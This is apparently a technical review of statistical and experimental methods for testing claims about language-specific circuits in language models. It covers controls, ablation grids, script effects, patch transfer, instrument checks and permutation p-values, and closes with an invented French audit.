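To check that a vector could pass their full test, Luo and colleagues built one to make a model continue English text in French. It passed in Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite when compared with 999 random vectors from each family. It also passed on the weakest results, with at least 95% of the 512 test items moving towards French in each model. A vector for reducing toxic language passed in DeepSeek-V2-Lite but not in Qwen3-14B.

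The sign-randomized family in these tests differed from the earlier one in that exactly eight of the 16 pairs in each block pointed each way, so any difference common to all 16 cancelled out. These controls may have retained much less of the French direction than independently reversed pairs would have, which would have made them easier to beat. Luo and colleagues caution that their alignment results don't carry over to this balanced family without a separate analysis.

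The passes also depend on pairs being almost equally likely to point either way. None held in a sensitivity analysis with Γ = 1.10. If Γ has its usual meaning, this allows odds of 1.10 to 1, or a probability of 52.4% instead of 50%. The French result is encouraging evidence that a language vector can have a specific effect, but a slight imbalance in how the pairs were written could remove its statistical support.

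### Equal alignment

Luo and colleagues also use the 960 vectors to examine how the effect varies with alignment when disruption is held constant. They group the selected vectors from all three families by their cosine with the real vector.

| Average cosine with the real vector | Average effect | Share of the real effect |
|---|---|---|
| −0.88 | −3.40 | −80% |
| 0.00 | 1.23 | 29% |
| 0.30 | 3.07 | 73% |
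| 0.69 | 3.84 | 91% |
| 0.90 | 4.13 | 97% |
| 1.00 (the real vector) | 4.23 | 100% |

The curve rises steeply and then flattens. Vectors with a cosine of only 0.30 to the real vector had almost three-quarters of its effect, so showing that the real vector has a larger effect than unrelated ones does not show that only its direction works. Reversing the real vector gave −3.90, which confirms that its direction matters.

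The curve describes one behaviour at one layer of one model, and Luo and colleagues decided to measure it after seeing the test results. The three families also differ in ways besides their cosines, so the curve can't show that alignment caused the differences in effect.

A true equal-alignment control fixes the cosine in advance. Luo and colleagues built such vectors from two parts, one along the readout direction and one at right angles to it:

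v(t) = L × (t ĝ + √(1 − t²) n̂)

Here L is the length of the real vector, ĝ is the unit vector in the readout direction, n̂ is a random unit vector orthogonal to ĝ, and t is the cosine between v and ĝ. They then adjusted the strength to match KL divergence as before. A tenfold increase in t, from .02 to .20, increased the average effect only about 2.5 times, from 1.70 to 4.27.

The real vector had a cosine of .154 with the readout direction. Based on the curve, artificial vectors with that cosine should have an effect of about 3.95. The real vector's effect was 4.23, or 7% more, so alignment and disruption together account for nearly all of it. With four random vectors at each level, it is hard to say whether the 7% difference is more than noise.

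For attention heads, if the candidate and the control change the same layer by the same amount and with the same alignment to the gradient, their first-order effects are equal. The candidate can then beat the control only if later components respond to it in a way that the gradient doesn't predict.

Huang and Liu found a case where later components made a large difference. They compared replacing head 26 in layer 33 with replacing the layer's other 31 heads together. The two changes were nearly equal in length (1.739 and 1.733) and in direct contribution to the log-odds of "7" over "5" (0.0224 and 0.0232). The final effects were 0.153 for head 26 and 0.034 for the other heads, a ratio of 4.5.

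Holding the outputs of the next two MLP blocks fixed shrank the gap between the final effects of head 26 and the other 31 heads from 0.119 to 0.0025, so the gap depended on how those blocks responded. On another prompt, fixing the blocks left the other 31 heads with a slightly larger effect than head 26, so the size of a head's advantage can depend on the prompt's wording.

Their measurement used the direct route from the heads to the logits. The full gradient also includes the slope of the response in later layers, so it might already have predicted part of the difference. An equal-alignment control has to specify whether it uses the direct-route direction or the full gradient.

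### Plotting effect against alignment for heads

Luo and colleagues tested vectors added to the residual stream, whereas a circuit consists of components that compute different outputs on different prompts. Their approach could still be adapted to heads. The following procedure is a proposal that none of these studies has tested:

1. Select candidate heads on one set of prompts, and compute the readout direction for each layer on the same set. Use new prompts for everything that follows, since heads chosen for their high scores will tend to score lower the next time.
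2. Patch each candidate and record the length of the change in its output, the cosine with the readout direction, and the effect on the language measure.
3. Do the same for other heads in the same layer, with the same kind of replacement value.
4. Fill the gaps with artificial changes. For each candidate, leave the head's own output in place and add v(t) to the residual stream where the head writes, with L set to the length of the candidate's change and t varied from −1 to 1.
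5. Plot effect against cosine, and check whether the candidate lies above the controls with the same cosine by more than their normal spread.

The artificial changes are needed because a layer of 32 heads may contain none that match the candidate in both length and cosine. In this invented example, every change has length 4 and the readout direction has length 1.

| Cosine with the readout direction | Average effect of controls | Middle 90% of controls | Candidate |
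|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.4 to 0.4 | none |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 to 1.2 | Head Q: 1.7 |
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.1 to 1.9 | Head P: 1.6 |

Heads P and Q have almost the same effect, so a ranking by ablation would put them side by side. Head P lies on the curve, so the size and alignment of its change are enough to explain its effect, though it may still be the head that writes the French answer. Head Q has twice the effect of controls with the same cosine, which suggests that later components respond to something particular in its output. The next experiment would be to hold the later MLP blocks fixed and see whether the excess effect disappears, as Huang and Liu did.

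A head could also fall below the curve, for example if a backup head compensates for the loss of that head's signal but not for a random change of the same size.

If n̂ is a random direction, it may be unlike anything the model normally writes, and later layers may respond weakly to it for that reason alone. Any real head would then lie above the curve. Taking n̂ from the output changes of other heads in the layer, after removing the component along ĝ, would make the controls more realistic. The experimenter should also repeat the comparison at equal KL divergence on unrelated text, because changes of equal length can disrupt the model by different amounts.

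For a circuit of 20 heads, separate plots would miss any interaction between the heads. A joint control would apply 20 artificial changes at once, each matching the length and cosine of one head's change. If the real circuit has a much larger effect than such sets of artificial changes, the heads work together in a way that their individual sizes and alignments don't explain. Showing whether the heads are specific to French would still require tests on other languages.

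## Testing the circuit on other languages, scripts and tasks

To find out whether a circuit is specific to French, an experimenter removes it and tests the model on French, on other languages, and on tasks that have little to do with language. Repeating this for every language's circuit gives a grid with one row per circuit and one column per test. The diagonal holds the results where circuit and test match. If a circuit is specific to its language, removing it harms performance on the matching test more than removing other circuits does.

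### Reading the grid

This invented grid shows how many percentage points of accuracy the model loses. The language tests use antonym prompts, and the addition test uses digits.

| Components removed | French | German | Hindi | Addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French circuit | 42 | 38 | 20 | 18 |
| German circuit | 39 | 41 | 21 | 19 |
| Hindi circuit | 20 | 19 | 50 | 18 |
| Addition circuit | 18 | 17 | 19 | 60 |
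| Random components | 5 | 5 | 6 | 4 |

Each column compares different circuits on the same test. Li and Subramani summarise a column by its specificity gap, which is the damage from the task's own circuit minus the average damage from the other tasks' circuits. For French this is 42 − 25.7 = 16.3 points. But the German circuit harms French almost as much as the French circuit does, so neither is specific to its language. The average hides this because it includes the Hindi and addition circuits, which do less damage to French. Experimenters should also report the difference between the task's own circuit and the most damaging other circuit, which is 3 points for French. Hindi has a gap of 30 points, and no other circuit harms it nearly as much as its own.

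The addition circuit helps to detect general-purpose components. Removing it lowers the French score by 18 points, compared with 5 points for removing random components. Part of the French circuit's effect therefore probably comes from components that the model needs for almost any task. An experimenter who tested only languages might mistake these components for a shared multilingual mechanism.

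Each row shows what else a circuit affects, but accuracy may be able to fall further on some tests than on others. If a model scores 95% in French and 40% in Hindi, its accuracy can fall much further in French. English results need particular care because of the English default.

### A real grid for three languages

In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) built such a grid for English, Chinese and Vietnamese. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, the technique behind RelP, to estimate how much each MLP neuron in LLaMA2-7B contributes to the output. For each language, they selected neurons whose contributions were unusually concentrated in a few inputs in that language. They then set these neurons to zero and gave the model a multiple-choice test in each language. They also zeroed the same neurons in the model's chat version, without repeating the search.

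The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points, calculated from their published scores.

| Neurons zeroed | English, base | Chinese, base | Vietnamese, base | English, chat | Chinese, chat | Vietnamese, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English set | 11.0 | 6.7 | 9.1 | 3.1 | 1.4 | 7.0 |
| Chinese set | 2.1 | 1.6 | 3.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| Vietnamese set | 10.6 | 6.5 | 14.9 | 2.9 | 2.2 | 12.0 |

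In the base model, only the Vietnamese set clearly harms its own language more than the other sets do. The English and Vietnamese sets do almost equal damage to English. The Chinese set harms Chinese less than either of the other sets does, and less than an equal number of random neurons (3.1 points). Le and Li nevertheless write that their method consistently outperforms random selection.

Their summary score, LangSpec-F1, makes the English set look more specific than it is. The score combines two quantities:

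precision = own drop / (own drop + largest drop in another language)

recall = own drop / original accuracy

LangSpec-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It uses only one row of the grid, so it doesn't reflect that the Vietnamese neurons harm English just as much. Indiscriminate damage can also produce a high score. If every language started from the same accuracy and a set of neurons reduced them all to zero, precision would be 0.5 and recall 1, for a score of 0.67. The best score in the base model's multiple-choice tests was 0.47, for Vietnamese.

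Even the "Vietnamese" neurons could partly be reading-comprehension neurons, because the Vietnamese test, Belebele, measures reading comprehension, whereas the English and Chinese tests are exams on academic subjects. Belebele exists in 122 language variants, so using it for all three languages would have removed this problem. Low starting scores also left little room for a loss. The base model scored 34.7% in Chinese, and guessing among four answers gives 25%.

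The Vietnamese set's effect on Vietnamese was 12.0 points in the chat model, compared with 14.9 in the base model. The English set no longer affected English most in the chat model, where zeroing it harmed Vietnamese more than twice as much as English. Le and Li also had GPT-4o rate the chat model's answers to open questions on a scale of 1 to 10. Zeroing the Vietnamese set lowered the ratings by 2.1 in Vietnamese, 1.3 in Chinese and less than 0.1 in English. These results support some transfer from the base model, but the chat model tests had no random control.

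### Circuits that every task needs

Li and Subramani applied the grid test to six English tasks: addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and two sets of science questions, one easy and one hard. They used five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families.

For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they selected the 10% of components with the highest scores. The circuit consisted of the components selected for at least half of the prompts. They set the circuit's outputs to zero and measured accuracy on 200 other prompts. As a control, they zeroed the same numbers of randomly chosen heads and MLP blocks from outside the circuit. They repeated the procedure with individual MLP neurons in place of components.

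| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of a prompt's circuit that is also in the task's circuit (median) | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Extra loss compared with the control, as a share of original accuracy | 56% | 11% | 49% | 50% |
| Specificity gap, in percentage points | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

A circuit from another task does almost the same damage as EAP-IG's component circuits, even though EAP-IG's circuits recur from prompt to prompt and do far more damage than the control, which would be enough to pass most of the tests that circuit studies report. RelP's larger gap comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, where it is 13.1 and 13.7 points. In the other three models it ranges from −1.0 to 1.1. Replacing components with their average outputs on corrupted prompts, instead of zeroing them, changed the two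 component gaps only to 1.6 and 6.9 points, so zeroing doesn't explain the lack of specificity.

Neurons have the opposite problem, in that removing a task's neuron circuit damages that task much more than removing other circuits does, but few of the circuit's neurons recur from one prompt to the next. The neurons that do recur may not be the ones that produce the answer. Li and Subramani repeated the test in Gemma-2-2B with sparse autoencoder features, which behaved much like neurons. Zeroing the 256 features that recurred across prompts for indirect object identification left accuracy at 100%. Zeroing the features that scored highest on each individual prompt lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20. They conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence template, and that different features select the name on different prompts. A set of features common to many French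 prompts could likewise encode the template those prompts share.

Li and Subramani tested whether discarding the components a circuit shares with other tasks makes it specific to its own task. They used circuits containing only the components that appeared for every prompt. The method worked for addition, which lost 95% of its accuracy when its exclusive components were removed, while the other tasks lost 25%. For each of the remaining tasks, removing the exclusive components harmed other tasks about as much as the task itself, or more.

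### How much overlap to expect

Switching the attribution method changed the circuit more than switching the task did. The EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56, while the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an index of 0.23.

The overlap between two languages' circuits should be compared with a floor, the overlap between unrelated tasks, and a ceiling, the overlap between repeated extractions for the same language. Random sets are too weak a baseline, because two sets that each contain 10% of a model's components have an expected Jaccard index of only about 0.05. Suppose French and German overlap by 0.60, French and addition by 0.56, and repeated French extractions by 0.80. The French–German overlap is then only one-sixth of the way from the floor to the ceiling, so it is little evidence of a shared mechanism, even though it is far above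 0.05.

The floor can be high because a model has few MLP blocks. Gemma 2 2B has 208 heads and 26 MLP blocks, so a circuit with 10% of its components has about 24. Li and Subramani found that EAP-IG's circuits in the Gemma models consisted almost entirely of MLP blocks. If all 24 components are MLP blocks, any two circuits share at least 22 of them, and their Jaccard index is at least 0.85 whatever the tasks. In the Llama and Qwen models, whose circuits contain more heads, the published counts imply an overlap of roughly 0.3 to 0.5. Experimenters should therefore measure the floor with the same model, method and circuit size as they use for the languages, and preferably calculate it separately for heads and MLP blocks.

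*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) compares circuits for ten English tasks in five models, measuring how much they overlap and how faithful each circuit is on the other tasks. The faithfulness scores form a grid showing how sufficient each circuit is for each task, and ablating the circuits produces a second grid showing how necessary they are.

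Their design also separates the form of a prompt from the task. Two of the tasks used the same kind of arithmetic, written as "2 * 1 + 3" in one and "two times one plus three" in the other. Their circuits overlapped more than most and could largely replace each other. When the prompt gave an expression in digits but asked the model to spell it out, the circuit was quite different from the one for calculating, so the instruction mattered more than the notation. A multilingual study could compare the circuit overlap between French and German versions of one task with the overlap between two different tasks in French.

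Circuits for grammar and arithmetic mostly failed on each other's tasks, but in Llama-3.1-8B the circuit for spelling out expressions could also do sums reasonably well. Kisako and colleagues suspect this is because they fixed circuit size at 2.5% of edges, which included edges that spelling doesn't need. They also caution that low overlap between circuits doesn't show that two tasks are independent, because a few shared edges can account for much of a circuit's performance.

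### Translation heads in other tasks

*The Interlingua Hypothesis* (Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes that language models translate by reading the source sentence into features that several languages and tasks share, then writing the target sentence from those features. If so, removing the heads that matter for translation should also harm tasks that involve no translation. The study did not include an unrelated task, which limits what it can show.

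One study used attribution patching to score the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B and Aya-23-8B in all 56 translation directions among eight languages. The scores were based on how much more probable the correct translation was when the model had read the matching source sentence rather than a different one. Some heads ranked in the top 20 in every direction, and most of the leading heads had scores of the same sign in all directions. When neither source sentence matched the target, the scores of Llama's top ten heads were about a fifth as large, so these heads respond to more than the presence of two languages.

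For each target language, the group then replaced the outputs of the ten highest-scoring heads with their averages over translation prompts. As a control, they did the same to random heads in the same layers. They found:

- Translation quality, measured by overlap with a reference translation, fell in all eight target languages, by roughly twice as much as with random heads.
- On multiple-choice knowledge questions in a single language, the model's preference for the right answer also fell more than with random heads.
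- On a test of grammatical acceptability, the effect was smaller.

Brinton and colleagues interpret this as preliminary evidence that translation reuses components from other language tasks, but general-purpose components would produce the same result. Unless the heads are also tested on a task like addition with digits, it is impossible to tell whether they carry shared multilingual features or merely help the model use any prompt. If the averages inserted during the knowledge questions came from translation prompts, they could also have wrongly signalled that the task was translation.

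Their other evidence comes from training rather than ablation. Training Llama on text that was 80% Xhosa, with no paired translations, raised its Xhosa-to-English score from 16.84 to 24.81, while training on paired sentences raised it to 24.88. This supports the idea that the model can reuse monolingual ability for translation, but it doesn't identify which heads do so.

### Separating a language from its script

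A circuit that affects Hindi but not French may be specific to the Devanagari script rather than to Hindi. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* tests this by automatically converting sentences in several languages to Latin letters. In Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, it selects neurons and sparse autoencoder features that are active mainly in one or a few languages, then repeats the selection on the converted sentences.

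The two selections for the same language usually had a Jaccard index below 0.3. Even removing the accents from romanized Hindi produced a largely different set. The selections for romanized text had almost no overlap with those for English, so the model doesn't simply treat Hindi in Latin letters as English. The larger models could translate romanized text reasonably well, so a failure to understand it probably doesn't explain the differences.

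Shuffling the words within each sentence, which keeps the vocabulary and script but destroys the grammar, had much less effect. Neuron selections from normal and shuffled text overlapped moderately or strongly in every language, often by more than 0.7 for languages with distinctive scripts. This is also a useful check on the method, because it shows that a second selection doesn't always produce a different list. But neurons that hardly react to lost grammar are poor candidates for a grammatical circuit.

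These overlaps cover only units associated with particular languages. A component that represents sentence meaning in every language would not be selected, so the results don't rule out extensive sharing elsewhere in the model.

The study also concludes that units unaffected by surface changes matter most for generating text. Its word-order experiment supports this conclusion, but its script experiment suggests the opposite. In the word-order experiment, zeroing the Hindi neurons selected in both normal and shuffled text multiplied Llama-3.2-1B's perplexity by 2.79, compared with 1.06 for random neurons. In the script experiment, setting the neurons selected for both versions of Hindi to their English averages raised the same model's perplexity by only 5%, whereas intervening on the neurons selected only for Devanagari multiplied Llama-3-8B's perplexity by 7.74. The two experiments used different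 replacement values, so they don't provide a single ranking of the neurons.

To help distinguish a language circuit from a script circuit, the grid could include columns for Hindi in Latin letters and for Marathi, a different language that also uses Devanagari.

| What the circuit serves | Hindi in Devanagari | Hindi in Latin letters | Marathi in Devanagari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi in any script | Harmed | Harmed | Spared |
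| Devanagari in any language | Harmed | Spared | Harmed |
| Only Hindi in Devanagari | Harmed | Spared | Spared |

The answers must be in the same script as the prompts, or the test will mix reading one script with writing another. Serbian is a good additional case because people ordinarily write it in both Cyrillic and Latin letters, so no automatic conversion is necessary.

### When a patch transfers between languages

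Patching a component's French output into a German run can change the German answer as expected because the two languages have similar representations, so this result alone doesn't show that they share a computation.

Suppose one head detects plural subjects in French by reading the article, and a different head detects them in German by reading the noun. Both write nearly the same vector, because the same later components use it to choose a plural verb. To first order, the effect of inserting the French signal into a German run is

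effect = g_German · δ_French

where g_German is the readout direction in the German run and δ_French is the change in the French head's output between singular and plural. Let g_German be (1, 0), the German head's own change (3, 0), and δ_French (2.7, 1.3). The French and German changes have a cosine of 0.9, and the French one produces an effect of 2.7, or 90% of the German effect. The formula contains nothing about how either head reached its result.

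A successful transfer therefore shows that later components in the German run can use the French signal. Transferring Ferrando and Costa-jussà's number direction between languages supports the same kind of conclusion. Their evidence that one head produces the signal in both English and Spanish comes from studying each language separately. In the invented example, ablating the French head on German prompts would not impair performance, which would show that the two languages use different heads. Transferring a vector with the same cosine similarity from an unrelated source would test whether similarity alone is enough.

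A failed transfer is ambiguous too. If French represented plurals along (0, 3) instead, the patch would have no effect even if both languages performed the same calculation. To allow for this, an experimenter can train a map that converts French activations into German ones before patching, but a flexible map might do part of the calculation itself. If the French head wrote only the noun's identity, the map could learn which nouns are plural and supply the number. Testing the map on new nouns would reveal simple memorisation, and restricting it to rotations would limit what it can add.

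### Triangulation

*Triangulation as an Acceptance Rule for Multilingual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Long, 2025) combines several of these checks into a rule for accepting or rejecting a circuit. The rule uses groups of prompts that have the same meaning but differ in language, script or style. Each language may have its own circuit, with trained maps for patching between them.

| Test | Intervention | Condition for passing |
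|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Remove the circuit | The measure falls by at least τ_N |
| Sufficiency | Patch the circuit from a prompt with a different meaning | The measure moves in the predicted direction by at least τ_S, and the inserted activations are within a distance δ of those they replace |
| Stability | Patch the circuit from a prompt with the same meaning in another language | The measure changes by at most ε |
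| Surface cues | Patch components that identify the language or script, leaving the circuit alone | The measure changes by at most ε |

Long calls the stability and surface-cue tests together "invariance". The experimenter samples many interventions of all four kinds, and the triangulation score is the proportion that pass. To be accepted, a circuit's score must reach a threshold η both overall and in each language. Long scores placebo circuits, which are either random or chosen to predict irrelevant properties, and sets η so that only a small fraction of them are accepted.

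The paper offers a protocol, and its main sections contain no experimental results. Long proposes to test the rule on models including Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2. One planned task measures a model's preference for a gender-inclusive form over a masculine or feminine one when translating into French. Changing the source language from English to German preserves the meaning, while changing the required gender alters it. Until someone runs the protocol, there is no evidence of how many real circuits would pass or how many false ones it would catch.

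*Towards Multilingual Mechanistic Interpretability*, a workshop abstract for the same proposal, instead requires the measure to have the same distribution in every language once the circuit's activations are known. A default bias elsewhere in the model could break that condition even if the circuit were correct. Long's version of the rule uses changes in the measure, so a constant contribution from outside the circuit largely cancels out.

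Long doesn't analyse the case where the bias is inside the circuit, but we can check it using the definitions. Suppose a head adds the same bias towards the inclusive form on every prompt. The table applies if the necessity test uses prompts that call for this form, sufficiency patches stay within one language, and surface cues have little effect on the measure.

| What the head does | Necessity | Sufficiency | Stability | Surface cues | Score with equal numbers of each test |
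|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to the required gender | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | 100% |
| Adds the same push on every prompt | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass | 75% |
| Adds a different push in each language | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass | 50% |
| Has no effect | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass | 50% |

The constant push fails the sufficiency test, because patching identical outputs changes nothing. But the rule averages the four tests, so a circuit can fail one completely and still be accepted. Random placebo circuits would typically resemble the head with no effect and score about 50%. If the experimenter set η at 60% on that basis, the rule would accept the constant push. Requiring a minimum pass rate on each test would prevent this. Adding heads with constant outputs to the placebos would also help.

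When the claim is about choosing the output language, the rule applies differently to a separate push for each language. The target language is then the property under study, and the prompts in a group vary in content instead. A head that writes one fixed vector for French and another for German would pass all four tests, as long as surface cues still had little effect. Accepting this head is reasonable because it carries the choice of language, even if it only passes that choice on.

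## Running the audit from start to finish

Most of the tests described so far come in several versions, and an experimenter who chooses among them after seeing the results can usually find one that passes. Three measures, four replacement values and five kinds of control give 60 versions of the same test. Even if the components had no special role, about three of the 60 would pass at the .05 level by chance. A sound audit therefore follows a fixed order. The experimenter checks the instruments, writes down the plan, scores the components, and only then tests the highest-scoring ones on new prompts.

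### Checking the instruments

A faulty measurement often produces a plausible number rather than an error message. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes six such failures from one research programme on how four open models refuse requests and represent moral judgments. None of the experiments concerns language choice, and each failure appeared in only one or two of the models, so applying the lessons to French is an inference. Four of the failures could easily occur in a multilingual study.

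The experimenter needs a positive control, a case where the effect is known to exist, to show that the method can detect it. In OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, Reblitz-Richardson measured how far a direction lies within a three-dimensional space of moral directions. Known moral directions scored only 0.40 to 0.47, while the top 5% of random directions scored above 0.557. The activations at the measured token had about 15 effective dimensions, so even a random direction overlapped heavily with any three of them. A low score therefore couldn't show that a moral signal was absent. In an audit of French behaviour, the positive control can be to copy the whole residual stream at a late layer from a French run into an English one. If the answer stays English, the code or the measure is probably at fault, and a null result for a single head isn't evidence that the head has no effect.

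To avoid the misplaced ablation described earlier, Huang runs automatic tests on the code before each experiment. The tests confirm that the intervention zeroes only the requested head and that removing the intervention restores the original output exactly.

A measure can also be too close to its maximum or minimum to show an effect. When Reblitz-Richardson swapped harmful and harmless content between matched requests in Llama-3.1-8B, the effect on refusal varied in sign from one pair to the next. The model already refused 83% to 100% of the harmful requests, so the measure was at its ceiling. The same swap changed the model's moral judgments consistently, so the patch itself worked. The measure of refusal was continuous, so replacing accuracy with a continuous measure doesn't always solve this. It is safer to include prompts on which the outcome occurs about half the time, such as English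 questions with a weak cue to answer in French.

Scores for individual heads can all be too large. For OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson added up the contributions of all components along one direction and divided the total by the actual value in the residual stream. The result should have been 1 but was 3.05. OLMo-3 normalises each block's output before adding it to the stream, and the calculation had left out this step. Including it gave 0.9999. The original check missed the error because it accepted any ratio above 0.90. The revised check requires a ratio between 0.90 and 1.10. Skipping the normalisation can also change the ranking of components. Here, the correction raised the MLP blocks' share from 0.23 to 0.384. Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 normalise block outputs in the same place, so anyone adding up direct contributions in those models needs the same check. Real patching doesn't have this problem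 because it runs the model's own normalisation.

Finally, an experimenter can measure too late, after the model's answer is already fixed. Reblitz-Richardson compared Llama and OLMo on a score that is positive when adding harmful content affects refusal more than removing it does. At layer 16, Llama scored +0.82 and OLMo −0.20, which suggested that Llama's refusals were much harder to reverse. But removing harmful content from Llama had a consistent effect at layers 8, 12 and 14 and almost none at layer 16, so the refusal was already determined by then. At layer 12, the scores were −0.28 and −0.54, a gap only a quarter as large. To find this point in a French audit, the experimenter can copy the residual stream from a French run into an English one at each layer and note where the answer begins to switch. Heads well after that layer may only carry forward an answer that earlier layers determined.

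Checks like these don't catch everything, and the note covers only failures that someone noticed. An earlier paper by Reblitz-Richardson reported a 7- to 15-fold difference in fragility between early and late layers, but correcting for activation scale reduced it to about twofold. A fresh reading after publication, not the checklist, exposed the error.

### What to fix before seeing results

The plan starts with the claim that the audit would support if every test passed, and the weaker claims to fall back on. Huang ranks claims about a component from weakest to strongest: its activity correlates with the behaviour, an outside classifier can read the relevant information from it, intervening on it has an effect, the effect is specific, and the component has a known role in the mechanism. The five copying heads in GPT-2 Small reached only the third level. *Position* (2026) asks authors to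 state in the abstract whether a claim is causal. It also asks them to list the assumptions behind the claim and explain how the conclusions change if these fail. An assumption in a French audit might be that no other route produces French when the candidate heads are missing.

In the plan, the experimenter then names one main measure and the replacement values. For a claim about output language, the three-part split of a component's output is a reason to replace that output with its mean over all languages, weighted equally. The experimenter can also predict a null result. If a head contributes only a constant push towards French, replacing its output with its mean over French inputs should barely change the measure.

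The plan states which properties the controls match and how many controls there will be. It also divides the prompts into three sets: one for scoring components, one for testing them individually, and one for the final test of the selected components together. The third set is necessary because testing the heads individually is a second round of selection. Huang split 200 prompts in half before computing any effects, but had only one round of selection.

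The pass rule specifies the threshold, the treatment of mixed results and the number of reruns. Huang tested whether the copying heads were specific to copying and got p = .078. A larger rerun, planned in advance as the only one, gave p = .274. Without that limit, an experimenter could have kept rerunning the test until a value fell below .05. Luo and colleagues fixed their pass rule before seeing the results and kept the negative verdict on their main steering vector, even after discovering that some controls closely resembled that vector.

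A negative verdict also requires an estimate of the smallest effect the test could have detected. Luo and colleagues estimated this with their artificial vectors of known alignment. In a preliminary version with 100 random vectors per family, the test detected a cosine of .20 with the readout direction but missed .15, which is close to the real vector's .154. Failing that test would therefore be weak evidence against a vector like the real one. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that their transfer test would reliably detect only advantages of at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. Reblitz-Richardson recommends calculating this detection limit from saved results before running more prompts. In one case on Llama, the calculation showed that no feasible number of prompts would resolve the question.

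### How many random draws a verdict needs

If b of B random control sets have at least as large an effect as the candidates, the p-value is

p = (b + 1) / (B + 1)

*Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) explains why the numerator and denominator each include an extra 1. If the candidates were no different from the controls, they would be equally likely to take any of the B + 1 places in the ranking, so their chance of coming first would be 1/(B + 1), which is never zero. Using b/B instead can give a p-value of exactly zero, which no correction for multiple tests can raise. Testing 1,024 ordinary heads against 1,000 draws each would produce about one such zero by chance.

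*Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) compared selected heads in four models with 100 random sets per model. None of the 400 random sets matched the selected heads' effect, and the paper reports p < .01 for each model. The formula gives 1/101, or .0099, the lowest value possible with 100 draws. The effect sizes are more informative than the p-values. In Mistral-7B, the selected heads changed the measure by −23.5%, while the random sets changed it by an average of −0.2% (SD 1.0%).

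Using several families of controls raises the number of draws needed. With three families, the Holm correction multiplies the smallest p-value by 3, the next by 2 and the largest by 1, then raises any corrected value that is lower than the one before it to match. With B draws per family, no corrected value can therefore be lower than 3/(B + 1).

| Draws per family | Smallest p-value, one family | Smallest p-value, three families with Holm |
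|---|---|---|
| 100 | .0099 | .0297 |
| 299 | .0033 | .0100 |
| 320 | .0031 | .0093 |
| 999 | .0010 | .0030 |

Luo and colleagues began with 100 draws per family and a threshold of .01. With so few draws, no vector could have met that threshold, however strong its effect, so they switched to 320. Even 299 draws would have been too few, because the smallest possible value would have been exactly .01, and it had to be below .01.

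A rule that requires the candidates to beat all three families doesn't strictly need the correction. A false claim has to pass every comparison, so it is no more likely to succeed than with one family alone. The correction matters when the experimenter reports each family's result as a separate finding.

*More Permutations Do Not Always Increase Power* (Cha, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proves that more draws can make a test slightly weaker. At the .05 level, both 99 and 118 draws allow up to four controls to match the candidates, so the extra 19 draws only add chances to fail. The paper recommends choosing the number of draws, B, so that (B + 1) times the threshold is a whole number. For the common thresholds, this means 99, 199 or 999 draws rather than 100, 200 or 1,000.

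A single head in a layer of 32 has only 31 others to serve as natural controls, so its p-value can't go below 1/32, or .031, however often the experimenter draws from them. Using artificial changes or sets of heads as controls avoids this limit. Extra draws also can't make up for too few prompts, because they make the p-value more precise but don't reduce the noise in the measured effect.

### A French audit with invented numbers

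Suppose a model has 32 layers of 32 attention heads, and a researcher proposes that 20 of these 1,024 heads are responsible for French output. All the numbers in this audit are invented. The prompts are antonym questions, and the measure is the logit of the French answer minus the logit of the English answer. It averages +5 on French prompts and −7 on English ones. The researcher used 200 pairs of prompts to choose the heads, and has set aside another 200 pairs for testing the heads individually and 200 more for the final verdict.

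The instrument checks pass, but they already rule out the claim that the 20 heads determine whether the model answers in French. Copying the last token's residual stream from a French run into an English one switches the answer to French from layer 14 onwards, and the heads are in layers 18 to 29. The audit can still test whether the heads carry the French signal to the output.

The table shows six of the 20 heads. Effects are drops in logits, and a dash means the head had already failed. The Spanish test uses the logit of the Spanish answer minus that of the English one, and the addition test uses the logit of the right sum minus that of a wrong one.

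| Head | Gradient estimate | Real patch | All-language mean | Controls with as large an effect (of 239) | Spanish | Addition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.04 | – | – | – | – | Estimate was wrong |
| B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 | – | – | – | Mostly adds English |
| C | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 30 | – | – | Size explains the effect |
| D | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.50 | General-purpose |
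| E | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.03 | French and Spanish |
| F | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.02 | Possibly French only |

The researcher first replaces each head's output on a French prompt with its output on the matching English prompt. The plan requires this swap to reduce the model's preference for French by at least 0.10. Three of the 20 heads fail, including head A, whose effect the gradient overestimated. For each of the other 17, the researcher can say that the swap weakens the preference for French.

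That claim doesn't imply that the head adds anything to French, because the patch also inserts an English signal. The next test instead patches in the head's mean output over English, French, Spanish and German prompts. A head passes if at least half of the original patching effect remains. Head B writes −0.8 along the readout direction on English prompts and 0 in the other languages, so its mean is −0.2 and its effect falls from 0.8 to 0.2. It fails, and is better described as an English head. Five heads fail in this way. For the 12 that remain, the claim becomes "The preference for French depends partly on what this head writes on French prompts."

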